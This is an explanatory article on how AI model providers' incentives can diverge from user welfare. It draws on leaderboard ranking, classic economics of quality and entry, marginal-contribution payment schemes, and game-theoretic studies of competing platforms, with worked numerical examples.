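# Incentives for AI model providers to build what benefits users

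## Who decides which AI models get built, and what would serve users best?

An AI model provider is a company that trains or serves an AI model and decides what kind of model it will be, such as one that is strong in law or code, passable at everything, fast, or cheap. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text, program code or other output in reply to a query. Training one is expensive, so a provider builds what it expects to bring in revenue, market share or a high place in a public ranking. Users want good answers to their own queries at a tolerable price. These aims often coincide, since people tend to buy what works, but they can diverge. Research in economics and computer science, most of it from 2025 and 2026, examines when they diverge and which rules could bring providers' choices closer to users' interests.

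### Providers, platforms, users and regulators

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an unusually well documented provider because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). Roughly 80% of its revenue comes from businesses, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

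Many customers pay AI providers per token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Others subscribe. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists monthly prices of $20 for one individual plan and $100 to $200 for another, alongside fixed-rate contracts that reserve capacity for large firms. Anthropic measures its growth by "run-rate revenue". According to a Reuters Breakingviews passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company calculates this by multiplying the last 28 days of usage sales by 13, multiplying a month's subscription revenue by 12, and adding the results.

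Usage fees and subscriptions give a provider different incentives. A subscriber pays the same amount for any number of queries within the plan's limits. A customer who pays by usage brings in revenue only when they send queries, and they can send the next one to another provider. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay this way and make no multiyear commitment. The fee for an answer depends on its length and the list price, not its quality, but a provider known for excellent answers can set a higher list price.

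Providers also earn income from licences. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which providers license models to platforms and the platforms serve the users, so a provider has to please the platform first. Cohere, for instance, supplies language models to other companies' platforms. The design service Canva builds outside image models into its product, so millions of people use those models without choosing one.

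A model's ranking earns its provider nothing directly, but it matters because other people act on it. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat public rankings as a credible sign of quality. A provider can also profit from ranking first in a narrower class, such as models below a certain price or models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone may download.

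A platform, such as OpenRouter, is an intermediary between providers and users. OpenRouter lets a developer reach many companies' models through one connection. It is also a router, a system that sends each query to one of several models or suppliers. In August 2026 OpenRouter (2026) reported that it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies. It charges each provider's list price and, on its standard plan, adds a 5.5% fee when a customer buys credit, according to the directory entry *OpenRouter Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*. OpenRouter promises to route queries by what is best for the user, but its fee grows with what customers spend, not with how well the chosen model suited them. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round*, describes a growing number of competing routing firms that offer businesses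 lower costs and less dependence on any single model maker.

Larger platforms have more mixed interests. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fried points out that these three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it.

Users range from people with free chatbot accounts to corporations with budgets of millions, and they favour different providers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% would use Google's Gemini and 5.4% would use Claude, although Claude sells very well to businesses. A theorist who writes about "the user" is therefore referring to groups with quite different queries.

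Regulators set the rules within which the others act. Providers now deal with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with which a company must normally register before it offers shares to the public. Its disclosure rules are the reason outsiders can read so much about Anthropic's income, but they do not govern how models are designed. Company law has slightly more bearing on a provider's motives. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and as its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose. Most formal work on these markets assumes that a provider pursues only revenue, market share or rank. This simplifies the motives of a company with such a duty, though competition for customers may make the assumption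 fairly accurate.

Each AI provider decides which models to build, each platform decides which of them to carry, and users decide which to use, so nobody in this market chooses the whole range of models on offer.

### How leaderboards and arenas rank models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark leaderboard ranks models by their scores, often averaged over several benchmarks, and whoever compiles it decides how much each benchmark counts. Models are easy to compare because they all get the same questions. Providers can also see in advance what kinds of questions will be scored.

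In a head-to-head arena, users write the questions. On the most prominent one, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena), a visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Providers may also enter unreleased models under codenames and test several variants. A variant's score reaches the public leaderboard if the provider decides to release that model and it meets Arena's policy.

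Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, counted over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models, with separate rankings for coding, mathematics and other categories. Arena now also sells evaluations, and its customers include the companies whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June 2026 that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the company's valuation that October as $3.1 billion. The company has told visitors to its site that their votes already affect how companies train models, which ones they release and what they try to improve next. This is the company's own account, but it fits the evidence that Hays and colleagues cite.

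To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each AI model a hidden quality score R, and the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

Pr(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the two scores matters. With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with a lead of one point it is about 73%. Nobody observes the scores directly, so a program searches for the set of scores under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood estimation, and sorts the models accordingly. This allows for the strength of the opposition: a model that happened to meet weak opponents gets less credit for its wins than a bare count would give it. The code is public,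 in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, and it also computes a margin of error for each score.

Differences near the top are small. When Hays and colleagues wrote, in March 2026, the first-ranked model on Arena won only 58% of its comparisons with the 20th, a lead of about 0.32 on the scale above. A model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer its answer, is also a limited measure, because voters choose the better answer but don't indicate how much better it is. A single score per model also can't show that one model is better at law and another at code. Category rankings show some of these differences, but the overall ranking, which gets most of the attention, combines them into one score.

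### Welfare, equilibrium and mechanisms

From here on, user welfare means the average value users get from the models they end up using, minus what they pay if a theory includes prices. Some papers call it consumer welfare. It depends on how good each model is at each kind of query and which model the user picks. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) compute it by multiplying the value of each model's answer to each task by the probability that users choose that model, then adding up the results. They mostly assume that users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which falls between always choosing the best answer and choosing any answer with equal probability. These users pick the better answer more often than not, and are most likely to err when the answers are close in value.

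Under this definition, welfare depends on the whole set of models, not only on the best one. Donahue and Raghavan mention the example of Max, a router run by Arena that passes each prompt to one of many models. Arena reported that Max scored higher than any individual model in its ranking. A router can do that only if the models differ in what they do well.

Social welfare is user welfare plus providers' profits, and some theories also count effects on third parties. A price cut leaves social welfare unchanged unless it changes how much people use the model, because the provider loses exactly what the user saves. Some papers use the term differently. Wei and colleagues define the "social optimum" as the highest user welfare that any combination of choices could achieve, leaving out profits.

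A best response is the choice that gives a provider the highest payoff, given what the others have chosen. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices that are all best responses, so no provider gains by changing its choice alone. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a small market in which the players are two platforms, each adopting one of two models. Half the users are type A and half are type B. Model 1 scores 0.90 with type A and 0.35 with type B; model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. Users go to whichever platform serves them better and split evenly if the platforms tie. A platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the quality they receive.

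Suppose both platforms start with model 2, each with half of all users and a payoff of 0.4125. A platform that switches to model 1 loses its type B users but gains every type A user, and its payoff rises to 0.45, so switching is its best response. Its rival is left with all the type B users and a payoff of 0.40. Switching too would reduce that to 0.3125, so the rival stays with model 2 and the market is in equilibrium. Users also gain, since average quality rises from 0.825 to 0.85. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't guaranteed to benefit anyone. Wei and colleagues also prove that some markets have no stable set of choices, so the platforms keep switching in a cycle.

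A mechanism is the rule that turns providers' choices or reports into rewards. Examples include Arena's method of converting votes into ranks, an auction for a router's traffic, and a tax on a certain kind of model. Changing the mechanism changes providers' best responses and therefore the equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the ratio of welfare in the worst equilibrium to the best achievable welfare, and it measures how much welfare can be lost to self-interested choice under a given mechanism. If the worst equilibrium yields 60% of the best achievable welfare, the ratio is 0.6. Some authors invert the ratio, so that larger numbers mean greater losses.

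### An example with two possible models

In an example with invented numbers, users send legal questions, coding problems and translations equally often. A model's score is the value of its answer to the user, and the incumbent model scores 0.2 on all three kinds of query. A new provider, the entrant, can build either a near-copy of the incumbent or a specialist. The near-copy scores 0.3 on legal questions, 0.3 on coding problems and 0.1 on translations. The specialist scores 0.9 on legal questions and 0.1 on the other two. The incumbent stays on the market in either case.

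If users always get the best answer available, user welfare is the average of the highest score for each kind of query:

| Models on the market | Legal | Coding | Translation | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| Incumbent and near-copy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.267 |
| Incumbent and specialist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.433 |

The entrant's weak spots do no harm here, because users keep going to the incumbent for those queries. The welfare a model adds, which economists call its marginal contribution, is 0.067 for the near-copy and 0.233 for the specialist. If the entrant built the near-copy and the market settled there, users would get about 62% of the welfare they would have had with the specialist.

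The example leaves out prices and the cost of building either model, and it assumes that users choose perfectly between models. When the three kinds of query are equally common, the specialist is the better addition for users. This holds even if they pick at random between the two models on offer, in which case welfare is 0.283 with the specialist and 0.217 with the near-copy. But if legal questions made up fewer than about one query in thirteen, with the other two kinds still equally common, users with perfect choice would do better with the near-copy. The entrant, however, will choose which model to build by what it earns.

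## Why can the most profitable model to build differ from the most useful one?

If every query brings in the same fee and users always pick the best answer, the near-copy in the example above would win all the legal questions and coding problems, which make up two thirds of queries. The specialist would win only the legal questions, which make up one third. If both models cost the same to build, the near-copy is more profitable, although the specialist adds 3.5 times as much to user welfare. Economists described the causes of such gaps long before language models existed, and their work suggests a way to pay providers that would close them.

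### Quality and the marginal customer

*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) studies a monopoly that chooses both the quality and the price of its product. When the seller improves the product, it can raise the price by what the improvement is worth to the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy. If it raises the price further, that customer leaves. Other customers may value the improvement far more, but a seller with a single price can't charge them more for it.

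With n customers, a small improvement raises revenue by n times its value to the marginal customer, but raises users' total benefit by n times its value to the average customer. The seller compares the improvement's cost with the added revenue, so it invests too little in quality when the average customer values quality more than the marginal one does, and too much when the marginal customer values it more.

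Suppose a provider has 100 subscribers, of whom 90 are casual users who would each pay at most $20 a month and ten are lawyers who would each pay at most $40. The best single price is $20, which brings in $2,000 a month. Better legal research would be worth $30 a month to each lawyer and $1 to each casual user, or $390 in total, and would cost the provider $200 a month. But the provider can raise its price by only $1 without losing the casual users. That would bring in an extra $100, which is less than the feature costs, so the provider doesn't build it. A livelier writing style, worth $3 a month to each casual user and nothing to the lawyers, would let the provider charge $23 and bring in an extra $300. If the new style costs $280 a month, the provider adds it, although users value it at only $270.

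The provider could instead sell two plans, keeping the $20 plan as it is and offering the lawyers one with the legal feature for $50. At that price, the lawyers are as well off as they would be on the $20 plan. Revenue rises by $300, so the provider now builds the feature. However, the casual users don't get it, even if giving it to them would cost nothing.

*Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models the general case of a seller that pays to develop one top-quality product and can then copy or degrade it for free. Welfare is highest when everyone gets the top version and the cost of a little more quality equals its value to the average buyer. The seller instead bases quality on its value to the buyer who values it least among those who get the top version, so it develops too little. In the example used for the paper's diagrams, a buyer of type θ gets a benefit of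 √q + θq from quality q, types are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and development costs q²/2. Welfare is then highest at a quality of 1, but the monopolist develops about 0.65 and sells a degraded version to the 19% of buyers who care least about quality. A ban on degraded versions would lower the top quality further.

Spence traced the problem to information. A regulator can learn from the price what the marginal customer will pay, but setting the right quality requires knowing how much customers value quality on average. Controlling the price alone can make matters worse. *Entry and Product Quality Under Price Regulation* (Beil, Kaserman and Ford, 1995) reports that Spence also showed that a monopoly with a regulated price supplies too little quality. In the example, if a regulator fixed the price at $20, neither improvement would increase revenue, because all 100 people already subscribe.

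### Business stealing and benefits the entrant can't charge for

A company deciding whether to enter a market makes two further errors from society's point of view. It counts customers taken from rivals as a gain, although the rivals lose as much as it gains. It also ignores any benefit to users above the price they pay. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) works out how the two errors combine.

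In their model, a large number of identical firms can enter a market by paying a fixed set-up cost. Those that enter then compete in some way that the model leaves open. Mankiw and Whinston compare the number that enter with the number that a planner would choose if the planner could limit entry but not control prices or output. The effect of one more firm on social welfare is

change in welfare = entrant's profit − (price − marginal cost) × sales the other firms lose + value of added variety that the entrant can't charge for

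where marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. The entrant considers only its profit. If all firms sell the same product, the last term is zero, and too many firms enter whenever the price exceeds marginal cost and each newcomer reduces the others' sales. (Since firms come in whole numbers, there can also be one too few, but never a larger shortfall.) In a standard case with a straight-line demand curve, seven firms enter where three would be best, and 26 where eight would be best. The loss of welfare is smaller than those numbers suggest: 7.8% and 3.8% of the most that the market could yield before set-up costs.

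When products differ, the uncaptured benefit of variety and business stealing push entry in opposite directions, and theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger. Under one common description of demand, the variety effect is always larger and too few firms enter, but Mankiw and Whinston found another description under which business stealing always is. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) adds that too few firms will always enter if a new firm increases its rivals' sales instead of reducing them.

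The firms in these models decide only whether to enter, but the same accounting applies to a provider deciding what to build. The change in social welfare equals the provider's profit plus what users gain, minus what rivals lose. The table gives three invented cases, in millions of dollars.

| Entrant's model | Entrant's profit | Rivals' loss | Users' gain | Change in social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
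| Close copy of a popular model | 40 | 50 | 5 | −5 |
| Moderately different model | 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Model for a neglected field | −10 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

For the moderately different model, the two errors cancel, so profit is an accurate guide to usefulness. The close copy is profitable but harmful on balance, because most of its income is taken from rivals. Nobody builds the model for the neglected field, because the provider can't collect the $40 million its users would gain.

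Mankiw and Whinston also show that the welfare loss disappears as set-up costs approach zero, if competition pushes prices down to marginal cost. AI providers are far from that case, because training a leading model is expensive and they have to charge more than the cost of answering a query to recover the training cost.

### Why rivals crowd together

*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) considers two shops on a street with customers spread evenly along it. Each customer buys the same amount and goes wherever the price plus the cost of carrying the goods home is lower. If shop A is a quarter of the way along the street, customers are best off if shop B is a quarter of the way from the other end, because nobody is then more than a quarter of the street from a shop. But B gets more customers by opening next to A, on the side towards the centre. If both charge the same price, B gets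 almost three quarters of the street. If A can move too, both end up in the middle, and the average customer's journey is twice as long as it needs to be.

Hotelling meant distance to stand for any difference between products. In one of his examples, two cider merchants can choose how sweet or sour to make their cider, and they end up selling nearly the same kind. In another, two political parties adopt similar programmes to win voters in the middle. He concluded that buyers everywhere face "an excessive sameness". If customers buy less when sellers are far from them, the sellers keep somewhat further apart, but in his view still not far enough.

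Hotelling's conclusion about crowding doesn't follow when shops compete on price. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that when the shops are close together, no pair of prices is an equilibrium. Neighbouring shops with the same goods can take each other's customers with a tiny price cut, which is a good reason to keep apart. The argument that competitors crowd together is therefore strongest where price plays no part, as with political parties, free chatbots or places on a leaderboard. Keeping apart doesn't always help users either. In the model from *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (2025), firms profit by improving what they already do better than their rival, but prices rise so much that consumers are worse off.

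### Paying each provider what it adds

All these gaps arise because a provider's income differs from what its model adds to welfare. Suppose that a platform or government instead paid each provider exactly its marginal contribution:

pay of provider i = W(a_i, a_−i) − W(a_−i)

Here a_i is the model that provider i builds and a_−i stands for everyone else's models. W is the total value of the answers users get, before anyone pays for them. The last term is the value users would get without provider i, so nothing that i builds can change it. If i switches from model a_i to model b_i, its pay therefore changes by

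W(b_i, a_−i) − W(a_i, a_−i)

which is exactly the change in welfare.

The best possible set of models is therefore an equilibrium. If a provider could raise its pay by switching to a different model, welfare would rise by the same amount, which is impossible because welfare is already at its maximum. The argument still works if models cost money to build, because the cost reduces the provider's profit and welfare equally, and the payer doesn't need to know the cost.

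Every switch that benefits a provider also raises welfare, which can't rise forever because the number of possible models is limited. So the endless switching that Wei and colleagues found in some markets can't happen here.

This payment removes each distortion described above. The provider with 100 subscribers would receive $390 a month for the legal feature and would build it. A company would earn nothing for taking a query from a rival whose answer was just as good. On Hotelling's street, a second shop next to one in the centre saves no customer any distance, so it would earn nothing. It would earn most by moving to a point one sixth of the street's length from either end, and if the shops kept taking turns to move, they would approach the two positions that are best for customers.

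For the near-copy and the specialist, the table compares this payment with payment by share of queries.

| Entrant builds | Share of queries won | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 67% | 0.067 |
| Specialist | 33% | 0.233 |

An entrant builds the near-copy if it is paid by its share of queries, and the specialist if it is paid its marginal contribution. The shares depend on how well users can tell answers apart. If users chose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values as the scores, they would often miss a difference of 0.1, and the near-copy would win 51% of queries and the specialist 54%. Payment by share would then slightly favour the specialist, but the specialist's marginal contribution would still be more than six times the near-copy's.

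### Why worse equilibria can survive

The best outcome is an equilibrium under this payment, but it may not be the only one. Suppose half of all queries are legal, half are about coding, and no models exist yet. Provider A can build either a legal model that scores 0.9 on legal queries or a coding model that scores 0.8 on coding queries. Provider B can build only a legal model, which would also score 0.9 on legal queries. Each model scores zero on the other kind of query.

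Welfare is highest, at 0.85, when A builds the coding model and B builds the legal one. Suppose instead that A has built the legal model and B has built nothing. Welfare is then 0.45, and A receives all of it. A would receive only 0.40 if it switched to coding, so it stays with the legal model. B has no reason to build a second legal model because it would add nothing. They would both have to change what they build to reach the better outcome, so users get only 53% of the welfare they could have had.

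In 2002 the computer scientist Adrian Vetta proved that, under certain conditions, the result can't be much worse than this. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016) restates the theorem. In terms of AI models, it requires that:

- Welfare is submodular, which means that a model adds less, or at least no more, when there are more other models on the market.
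- Adding a model never lowers welfare.
- Each provider's pay is at least its marginal contribution.
- All the providers' pay together is no more than total welfare.

Every equilibrium then achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. Let s be the models built in some equilibrium, o the best possible set, and W(s) and W(o) their welfare. Adding all of o to s gives at least as much welfare as o alone. Because returns diminish, the welfare gained by adding all of o is at most the sum of what each provider's model in o would add if that provider alone switched to it. Each of those amounts is at most what the provider would be paid after switching, which in equilibrium is no more than it is paid now. Current pay adds up to at most W(s), so W(o) is at most 2W(s).

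*Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) notes that paying marginal contributions satisfies the two conditions on pay whenever welfare is submodular. The guarantee can't be improved without further assumptions, because if A's coding model scored 0.9 instead of 0.8, the bad equilibrium would give exactly half of the best welfare. Goodwill among providers doesn't raise the guarantee either, since *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves the same bound for players who give some weight to everyone's welfare as well as their own pay.

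The guarantee weakens if some providers receive less than they contribute. According to *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013), if each provider receives at least a fraction γ of its marginal contribution and the conditions on welfare hold, every equilibrium achieves at least γ/(γ + 1) of the best possible welfare, which is one third when γ = 1/2.

Whether these conditions hold for AI depends on the market. They hold if users always get the best answer available, since an extra model can then only help, and it helps less when the existing models are already good. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) shows that a game between people who compete using AI tools also meets Vetta's conditions. But if users often choose badly, a poor new model can attract queries and lower welfare. Submodularity fails when models complement each other. For example, a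 model that checks code for errors may be worth more once another model writes a lot of code. In such markets, the best outcome is still an equilibrium under marginal-contribution pay, but Vetta's theorem no longer limits how bad other equilibria can be.

### What the payment requires

A payer would first have to measure answer quality on a scale that shows how much better one answer is than another. Arena votes don't do this directly. If users always noticed the better answer, the near-copy's 0.1 advantage on a coding problem and the specialist's 0.7 advantage on a legal question would each count as one win.

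The payer also needs to estimate what users would have received without the model. Economists have faced this problem in other industries. For example, *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* used data from 135 US metropolitan areas to estimate how listening and revenue vary with the number of stations. AI providers tend to release the same model in many places at once, so there are fewer separate markets to compare. A router can make the estimate more easily by also sending a sample of queries to the second-best model and comparing the answers. Some auctions for a router's queries also use the providers' bids to base payments on marginal contributions.

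The payment would have to replace a provider's other income from the model, or at least outweigh it. A company that was paid its marginal contribution and also kept a fee for each query would still have a reason to take queries from its rivals.

If users had to fund the payments to providers themselves, they would be better off with the near-copy, even though the specialist creates more value. If the entrant builds the specialist, it receives 0.233. The incumbent is still the best model for coding and translation, so it receives 0.067, the amount by which welfare would fall if it left. These payments total 0.300 out of welfare of 0.433, which would leave users with 0.133. With the near-copy, the payments total only 0.100, and users would keep 0.167. In effect, users would pay for the whole advantage of the best answer over the second-best one, and a near-copy reduces that advantage by making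 the second-best answer better.

A payer could avoid this by raising the money elsewhere or by paying every provider the same fraction of its marginal contribution. If that fraction were one third, the specialist would still earn 3.5 times as much as the near-copy, and users who funded the payments would keep 0.333 if the specialist were built and 0.233 if the near-copy were built. But a provider would then refuse to build any model that cost more than a third of what it added to welfare.

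## Does competition between providers close the gap?

Competition gives users more models to choose from and gives providers a reason to serve people whom their rivals serve badly. In some formal models, competition leaves users almost as well off as they could be. In others, providers converge on one popular model, or better technology makes users worse off. The outcome depends largely on how much better than its rivals a model must be to win a user over, and on whether users can tell a good answer from a bad one.

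### Platforms that choose from a shared pool of models

The two-platform market in the first section is a small case of a general game that Wei and colleagues analyse. Providers supply a pool of models, each of N platforms adopts one, and users of several types choose between the platforms. A model's score for each type of user is the average quality those users get from it. Users again go to whichever platform serves them best, and a platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the quality they receive. Only the platforms choose strategically in this game, but the same arithmetic would apply to providers that sell directly to users and could each build any model in the pool.

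Wei and colleagues split the payoff into two parts:

payoff = (T + δ) / N

T is the model's average score across all users. The second part, δ, is the "deviation advantage", which measures how well the model does against the models that rivals have adopted. Each type of user adds to or subtracts from δ in proportion to its share of the population. If the platform is one of A platforms that tie for best with a type, that type adds (N − A)/A times the model's score. If a rival is better, the type subtracts the model's score.

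In the earlier example, model 1 was slightly better than model 2 for type A users and much worse for type B, so its average was lower, at 0.625 against 0.825. But a platform that offers model 1 when its rival offers model 2 has a deviation advantage of 0.275, while the rival's is −0.025, so the platform's payoff is 0.45 and the rival's is 0.40. Now suppose that model 1 scored 0.60 with type A and 0.65 with type B, and model 2 scored 0.70 and 0.95. The averages would be the same, but model 1 would no longer be the better model for any users, and both platforms would adopt model 2. A model with a poor average can therefore remain in use if it is the best one for some users.

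Wei and colleagues prove that some markets never settle, using an example in which two platforms choose among three models and three types of user are equally common.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Model 1 beats model 2 by attracting two of the three user types, and in the same way model 2 beats model 3 and model 3 beats model 1. As in rock, paper, scissors, the platform with the losing model can always do better by switching models. This instability does not make users worse off on average, because any two different models give them an average of 0.167, the most that two platforms can provide. However, each type in turn gets the poorer service.

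### When every platform adopts the same model

If all N platforms offer the same model, each receives T/N. They will keep offering it if no platform could earn more by switching to another model and serving only the users who prefer it. Suppose one model scores 0.8 with everybody, while another scores 0.7 with a majority of users and 0.9 with the rest. With two platforms, both adopt the first model if the majority makes up at least 56% of users. The threshold rises to 70% with three platforms and 91% with ten, because a platform that shares the market with more competitors gives up less by switching to serve a small group.

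Wei and colleagues also give a simpler rule, which ignores the number of platforms and would put the threshold at two thirds in this example. Its proof leaves out the users a platform takes from its rivals when it switches, and the rule fails with three platforms. If the majority is exactly two thirds, each platform earns 0.267 by staying but could earn 0.300 by switching.

Convergence can make a new model harmful. In another example, Wei and colleagues add a third model to the market with two equally common types of user.

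| | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Model 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.840 |

Before model 3 arrives, one platform offers model 1 and the other model 2, and user welfare is 0.85. Afterwards both platforms adopt model 3, and welfare falls to 0.84. Type A users gain 0.01, but type B users lose 0.03 because model 3, although the best all-round model in the pool, replaces the model that served them best.

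Adding a third platform would reverse the loss. If all three offered model 3, each would earn 0.28, but any of them could earn 0.40 by offering model 2 to type B users instead. The market settles with two platforms offering model 3 and one offering model 2. Welfare is then 0.855, the maximum possible with these models.

### Why self-interest misses the best outcome

The platforms' payoffs in this game add up to user welfare, but the platforms don't maximise welfare because each considers only its own payoff. If one of the two platforms that offer model 3 switched to model 2, welfare would rise by 0.015. But the switching platform would lose 0.020, while its rival would gain 0.035 because it would have all the type A users to itself.

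Business stealing, described in the previous section, can keep competition from closing the gap. A platform's payoff counts the full quality that its users receive, including what they would have received from a rival anyway. An appendix by Wei and colleagues gives an extreme case with six types of user and six models. One platform offers model 3, and the other earns the most by offering model 6. Model 1 would be better for two types that model 3 serves badly, scoring 0.267 and 0.172 with them, against 0.183 and 0.160 for model 6. But model 6 also beats model 3 with another type by about 0.00002, and that lead attracts 16% of all users. The second platform therefore earns more with model 6 than it would with model 1 (0.077 against 0.070), although users get less (0.200 against 0.215).

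The appendix's conclusion that a third platform would lower welfare comes from assigning the 0.200 to the wrong set of models. With the figure assigned correctly, the third platform raises average welfare to 0.210. In the same paper's simulations, where platforms chose between five versions of an image generator, welfare also rose as the number of platforms grew from one to six, though it never reached the optimum.

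If scores can't be negative, every equilibrium gives users at least half of the best possible welfare. The game then meets Vetta's conditions for this guarantee, because users always get the best model on offer and each platform earns at least its marginal contribution. The guarantee doesn't apply while a market is cycling.

The actual loss can be close to half of the achievable welfare. Suppose half of all users want general help and the other half are split equally among ten niche groups. One model serves the general users perfectly and nobody else, and ten other models each do the same for one niche. If ten platforms all offer the general model, each earns 0.05. A platform that moved to a niche would also earn 0.05, so none has a reason to move and welfare can stay at 0.50. With one general platform and nine platforms serving different niches, welfare would be 0.95.

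Providers can respond by designing models for underserved users, but this may leave users as a whole worse off. Wei and colleagues consider an entrant that weights each type of user by how common the type is and how likely the new model is to beat the best existing one. They tried two ways of training an image generator based on this approach. When they built the weighting into the training objective, the new model replaced the previous favourite, welfare rose, and users were spread more evenly across the platforms. When they only changed the mix of training images to suit the most promising types, the new model came close to the previous favourite, and welfare fell.

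### When better data makes users worse off

Concern about competition between AI models predates the current market for language models. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies providers that compete for market share with classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. Each user has a question with one right answer and picks a provider that gets it right, if there is one.

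In the simplest example, the right answer is "yes" for 60% of users and "no" for the rest, and three providers know nothing else about the users. If all three said yes to everybody, each would get a third of the market. A provider that switched to no would get 40%, so one of them switches. Every user can then find a provider with the right answer, whereas a single provider would give 40% of them the wrong answer.

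Suppose better data splits the users into two equally large groups, where 60% of the first group need the answer no and 80% of the second need yes. A single provider could now reduce its error rate to 30%. Competing providers still disagree in the first group, but they all say yes in the second, because a provider that said no would win only 20% of that group instead of a third. As a result, no provider gives the right answer to the users in the second group who need no, who make up 10% of the whole population.

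| | Poor data | Better data |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the best single provider | 40% | 30% |
| Users wrongly answered, if they can recognise the right answer | 0% | 10% |
| Users wrongly answered, if they pick a provider at random | 47% | 33% |

The last row, which isn't in the paper, applies the same providers' answers to users who can't tell which answer is right. Better data helps these users, so the paradox depends on users being able to recognize a right answer.

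The number of providers also matters. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that m providers all give the majority's answer wherever the minority is smaller than 1/m. Six providers would be enough to serve the 20% minority in the example. They also ran simulations with a standard set of small photographs, in which providers built classifiers on top of five existing image-recognition networks. Again, features that reduced a single provider's error sometimes left users worse off under competition.

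### A market in which competition helps

*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses a similar model but reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its main result about users is that competition raises their welfare, defined as the share of users for whom at least one provider is right. Einav and Rosenfeld prove that if two providers start with the same classifier and then compete for market share, welfare in equilibrium is at least as high as at the start. Wei and colleagues instead cite the paper as evidence that equilibria miss the social optimum.

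For any number of providers n, if all of them can use the same classifiers, a provider that adopts the most accurate one gets at least 1/n of the users for whom that classifier is right, because at worst it shares all of them with every rival. In equilibrium each provider must already have at least that many users, or it would switch to that classifier. The providers' market shares add up to welfare, so welfare is at least as high as the accuracy of the best single classifier.

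Competition doesn't close the gap in the game that Wei and colleagues study. Suppose one model scores 0.80 with a majority of 80% of users and 0.90 with the other 20%, while a second model scores 0.81 with the majority and 0.50 with the minority. A platform without rivals would choose the first model, which gives users 0.82 on average. Two competing platforms would both choose the second, which gives users 0.748. If either switched back to the first model, it would lose the whole majority because that model scores 0.01 lower with them. In the accuracy market, however, an answer is either right or wrong, so a rival can't win users by being slightly better.

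The outcome therefore depends heavily on how sharply users respond to small differences between models. If users in the same example chose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these scores, a lead of 0.01 would win barely more than half of the majority. Both platforms would then adopt the first model, and welfare would be 0.82. Users are better off here when they overlook small differences, because platforms no longer compete over those differences.

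Einav and Rosenfeld also differ from Jagadeesan and colleagues in assuming that users leave the market if no provider serves them correctly, which makes competition work better for minorities. In the earlier model, these users choose a provider at random and count towards its market share. Suppose three providers all give the majority's answer, and 30% of a group need the minority answer. If everybody stays, each provider gets a third of the group, so none would gain by switching to serve the 30%. If the badly served users leave, each provider gets only a third of the remaining 70%, or about 23% of the group, so one that switched would gain users.

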